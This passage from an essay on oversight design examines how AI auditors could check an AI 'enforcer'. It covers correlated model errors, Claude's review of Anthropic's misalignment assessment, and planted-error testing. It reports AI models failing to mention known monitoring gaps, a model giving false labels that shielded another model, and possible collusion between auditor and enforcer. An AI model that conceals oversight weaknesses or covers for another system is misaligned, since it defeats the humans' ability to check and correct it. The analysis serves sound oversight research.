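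The correlations for forecasts and estimates describe the size and direction of errors, so they shouldn't go directly into the formula for missed violations. Answering questions on Colombian law is closer to what judges do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

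Judges with several auditors should therefore be wary of letting them vote. If 14 auditors accepted the enforcer's account and one pointed to a flood notice, a vote would discard the only useful finding, so it would be better for the judges to look at the notice.

These studies mostly concern errors in models' knowledge or reasoning. An enforcer and an auditor could also make the same mistake because they have the same evidence. No camera filmed the families who left by boat, so a rival with completely different training would be no more accurate about them than a copy of the enforcer.

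### When Claude reviewed an assessment of Claude

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's 24-minute review of the assessment. The Next Web reports that the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew.

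The auditor, Mythos 5, was one of the models under assessment, not a rival system. Anthropic had trained it, chosen its instructions and controlled what it could see. The review opened by acknowledging the conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models."

It found the section candid and largely faithful, but said that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into that data. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents it considered most informative about the models' alignment, when Anthropic could have published a less detailed version. It disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the official level of risk.

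Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it released the report anyway. An auditor's findings may change little if they arrive just before a deadline and nobody has to act on them.

The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise because an admission against one's own interest is more persuasive than a claim that serves it. Outsiders can also check part of the complaint about training data. As thezvi points out, Anthropic admits elsewhere in the report that the filters had been misconfigured for several generations of models, and a careful reader could have connected the two passages. But only someone with internal access could have judged the importance of the redacted incident, so this criticism told the public something it could not have worked out. The public can't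 verify Claude's opinion of the incident, but it can now ask about that incident specifically.

Readers can conclude much less from the finding that the section was largely faithful. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR were far more critical of the company's evidence. The two reviews don't strictly conflict, because a report can faithfully describe inadequate evidence. Claude's task was to compare the draft with what Anthropic knew, while METR asked whether the evidence was good enough.

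Claude might also have missed some important problems. According to thezvi, Anthropic says that its monitoring has predictable gaps and can be disabled in simple ways, but Mythos 5 and other models didn't mention these weaknesses when the company asked them to guess the most important ones. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that a model will exploit the gaps, but it is a reason not to rely on the same models as auditors, because they either missed the weaknesses or kept quiet about them.

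Self-review can still be useful when the model is not the one under suspicion. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 rate the safety of each conversation immediately after it responded. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger separate classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The technique also exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But the ratings mainly assessed whether a user was asking for something harmful, whereas an enforcer reviewing its own decision to cut off the settlement would be judging its own conduct.

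### Depending on the auditor instead

A critic could say that the auditor leaves the judges with the same problem. They couldn't read two million records to check the enforcer, and they can't read them to check the auditor either. They could appoint a second auditor to check the first, but then they would need a third to check the second, and at some point they would have to trust an AI whose work they can't check.

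The best reply is that a layperson can notice when two sources disagree. Judges who hear only the enforcer get no warning when it is wrong. If an auditor with the same error rate contradicts it, the odds of captivity fall from 9:1 back to even, so the judges know they can't rely on the enforcer's report alone. This is true at any correlation below 1 between the two systems' errors, but a higher correlation makes the warnings rarer. An independent auditor would object to 90 of every 100 false accusations, while one with a correlation of 0.5 would object to 45.

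When the AI systems disagree, the judges know where to send an investigator, though not which system is right. Often they can check the evidence themselves instead, without having to trust the auditor. For example, an auditor that reports a flood notice can give them the notice's number so they can look it up and read it.

The regress therefore stops when an auditor finds something the judges can check, but continues when it reports finding nothing, because the judges then have nothing to look up. Even if they checked a random sample of the records it dismissed, they would probably miss a single decisive message.

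Judges might also mistake close agreement between the enforcer and the auditor for proof that little remains hidden. They could estimate the total number of violations the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose there are 1,000 violations, and the enforcer and auditor each find 900. If their errors are independent, they will have 810 findings in common, and the estimate will be 900 × 900 ÷ 810, or 1,000, which is correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they will have 855 findings in common, and the estimate will be about 947. The two systems will have found 945 between them, so the judges will think that about two violations remain undetected when there are actually 55.

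Collusion could make agreement even more misleading. Two AI systems might protect each other because they had communicated, or because their training had given them the same aims. They might not need contact, since Claude Mythos Preview gave false labels that would protect another model's behaviour without arranging anything with it. Judges could let the auditor question the enforcer only through a fully recorded channel, and reward the auditor for exposing faults. Neither precaution would rule out collusion, which is one reason to keep some human investigators.

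### What a useful rival would need

An auditor should come from a different developer and have different training, since even another developer's model could have learned the enforcer's mistakes if it was trained on the enforcer's outputs. Goel and colleagues tried this arrangement on exam questions by having models from several developers judge one another's answers. The evidence conflicts on whether models from the same family tend to share errors, so human judges should measure the overlap in errors on cases like their own instead of inferring it from the companies' names.

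The rival might not need to be as capable as the enforcer. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by small ones. A small model answered some test questions correctly that its larger partner got wrong, even when the larger one had trained on correct labels. After training on the small model's labels instead, the larger one got 42% of these questions right. A weaker system can evidently contain knowledge that a stronger one lacks. Training on the small model's labels helped most when the two models made different mistakes.

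The auditor also needs its own access to data. It should read the raw records without using the enforcer's search tool and compare them with film from the judges' cameras. Anthropic gave Claude wide access for its review, which helped make the comment on the redacted incident possible. But Anthropic was also the organization under review, and in the settlement the judges should control the auditor's access.

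An auditor's developers should reward it for faults that a person has confirmed. The critic that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used in training came close to this, but they rewarded it for persuading an AI judge. A small penalty for false alarms would discourage an auditor from reporting everything. If a confirmed fault added four points and a rejected one subtracted one, the auditor would gain on average by reporting anything with more than a 20% chance of being a real fault. However, an auditor trained this way might neglect faults that are hard for people to confirm, such as a misleading pattern spread over thousands of messages.

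The judges should test the auditor with planted errors. Their staff could copy old case files, change some sentences in the summaries, remove important records, and see what the auditor found. Anthropic's tests of its monitors revealed that the second stage was discarding real cases, which shows why such testing is worthwhile. If the judges gave the same 200 planted errors to the enforcer and the auditor, they could also measure the correlation between the two systems' misses. With each system missing 20, they would miss about two of the same errors if their misses were independent and about 11 if the correlation was 0.5.

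The planted errors, like the volunteer's test at the gate, would have to look real. The judges' staff can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. If none of them knew that people left the settlement by boat, no test would include a missing camera at the jetty.
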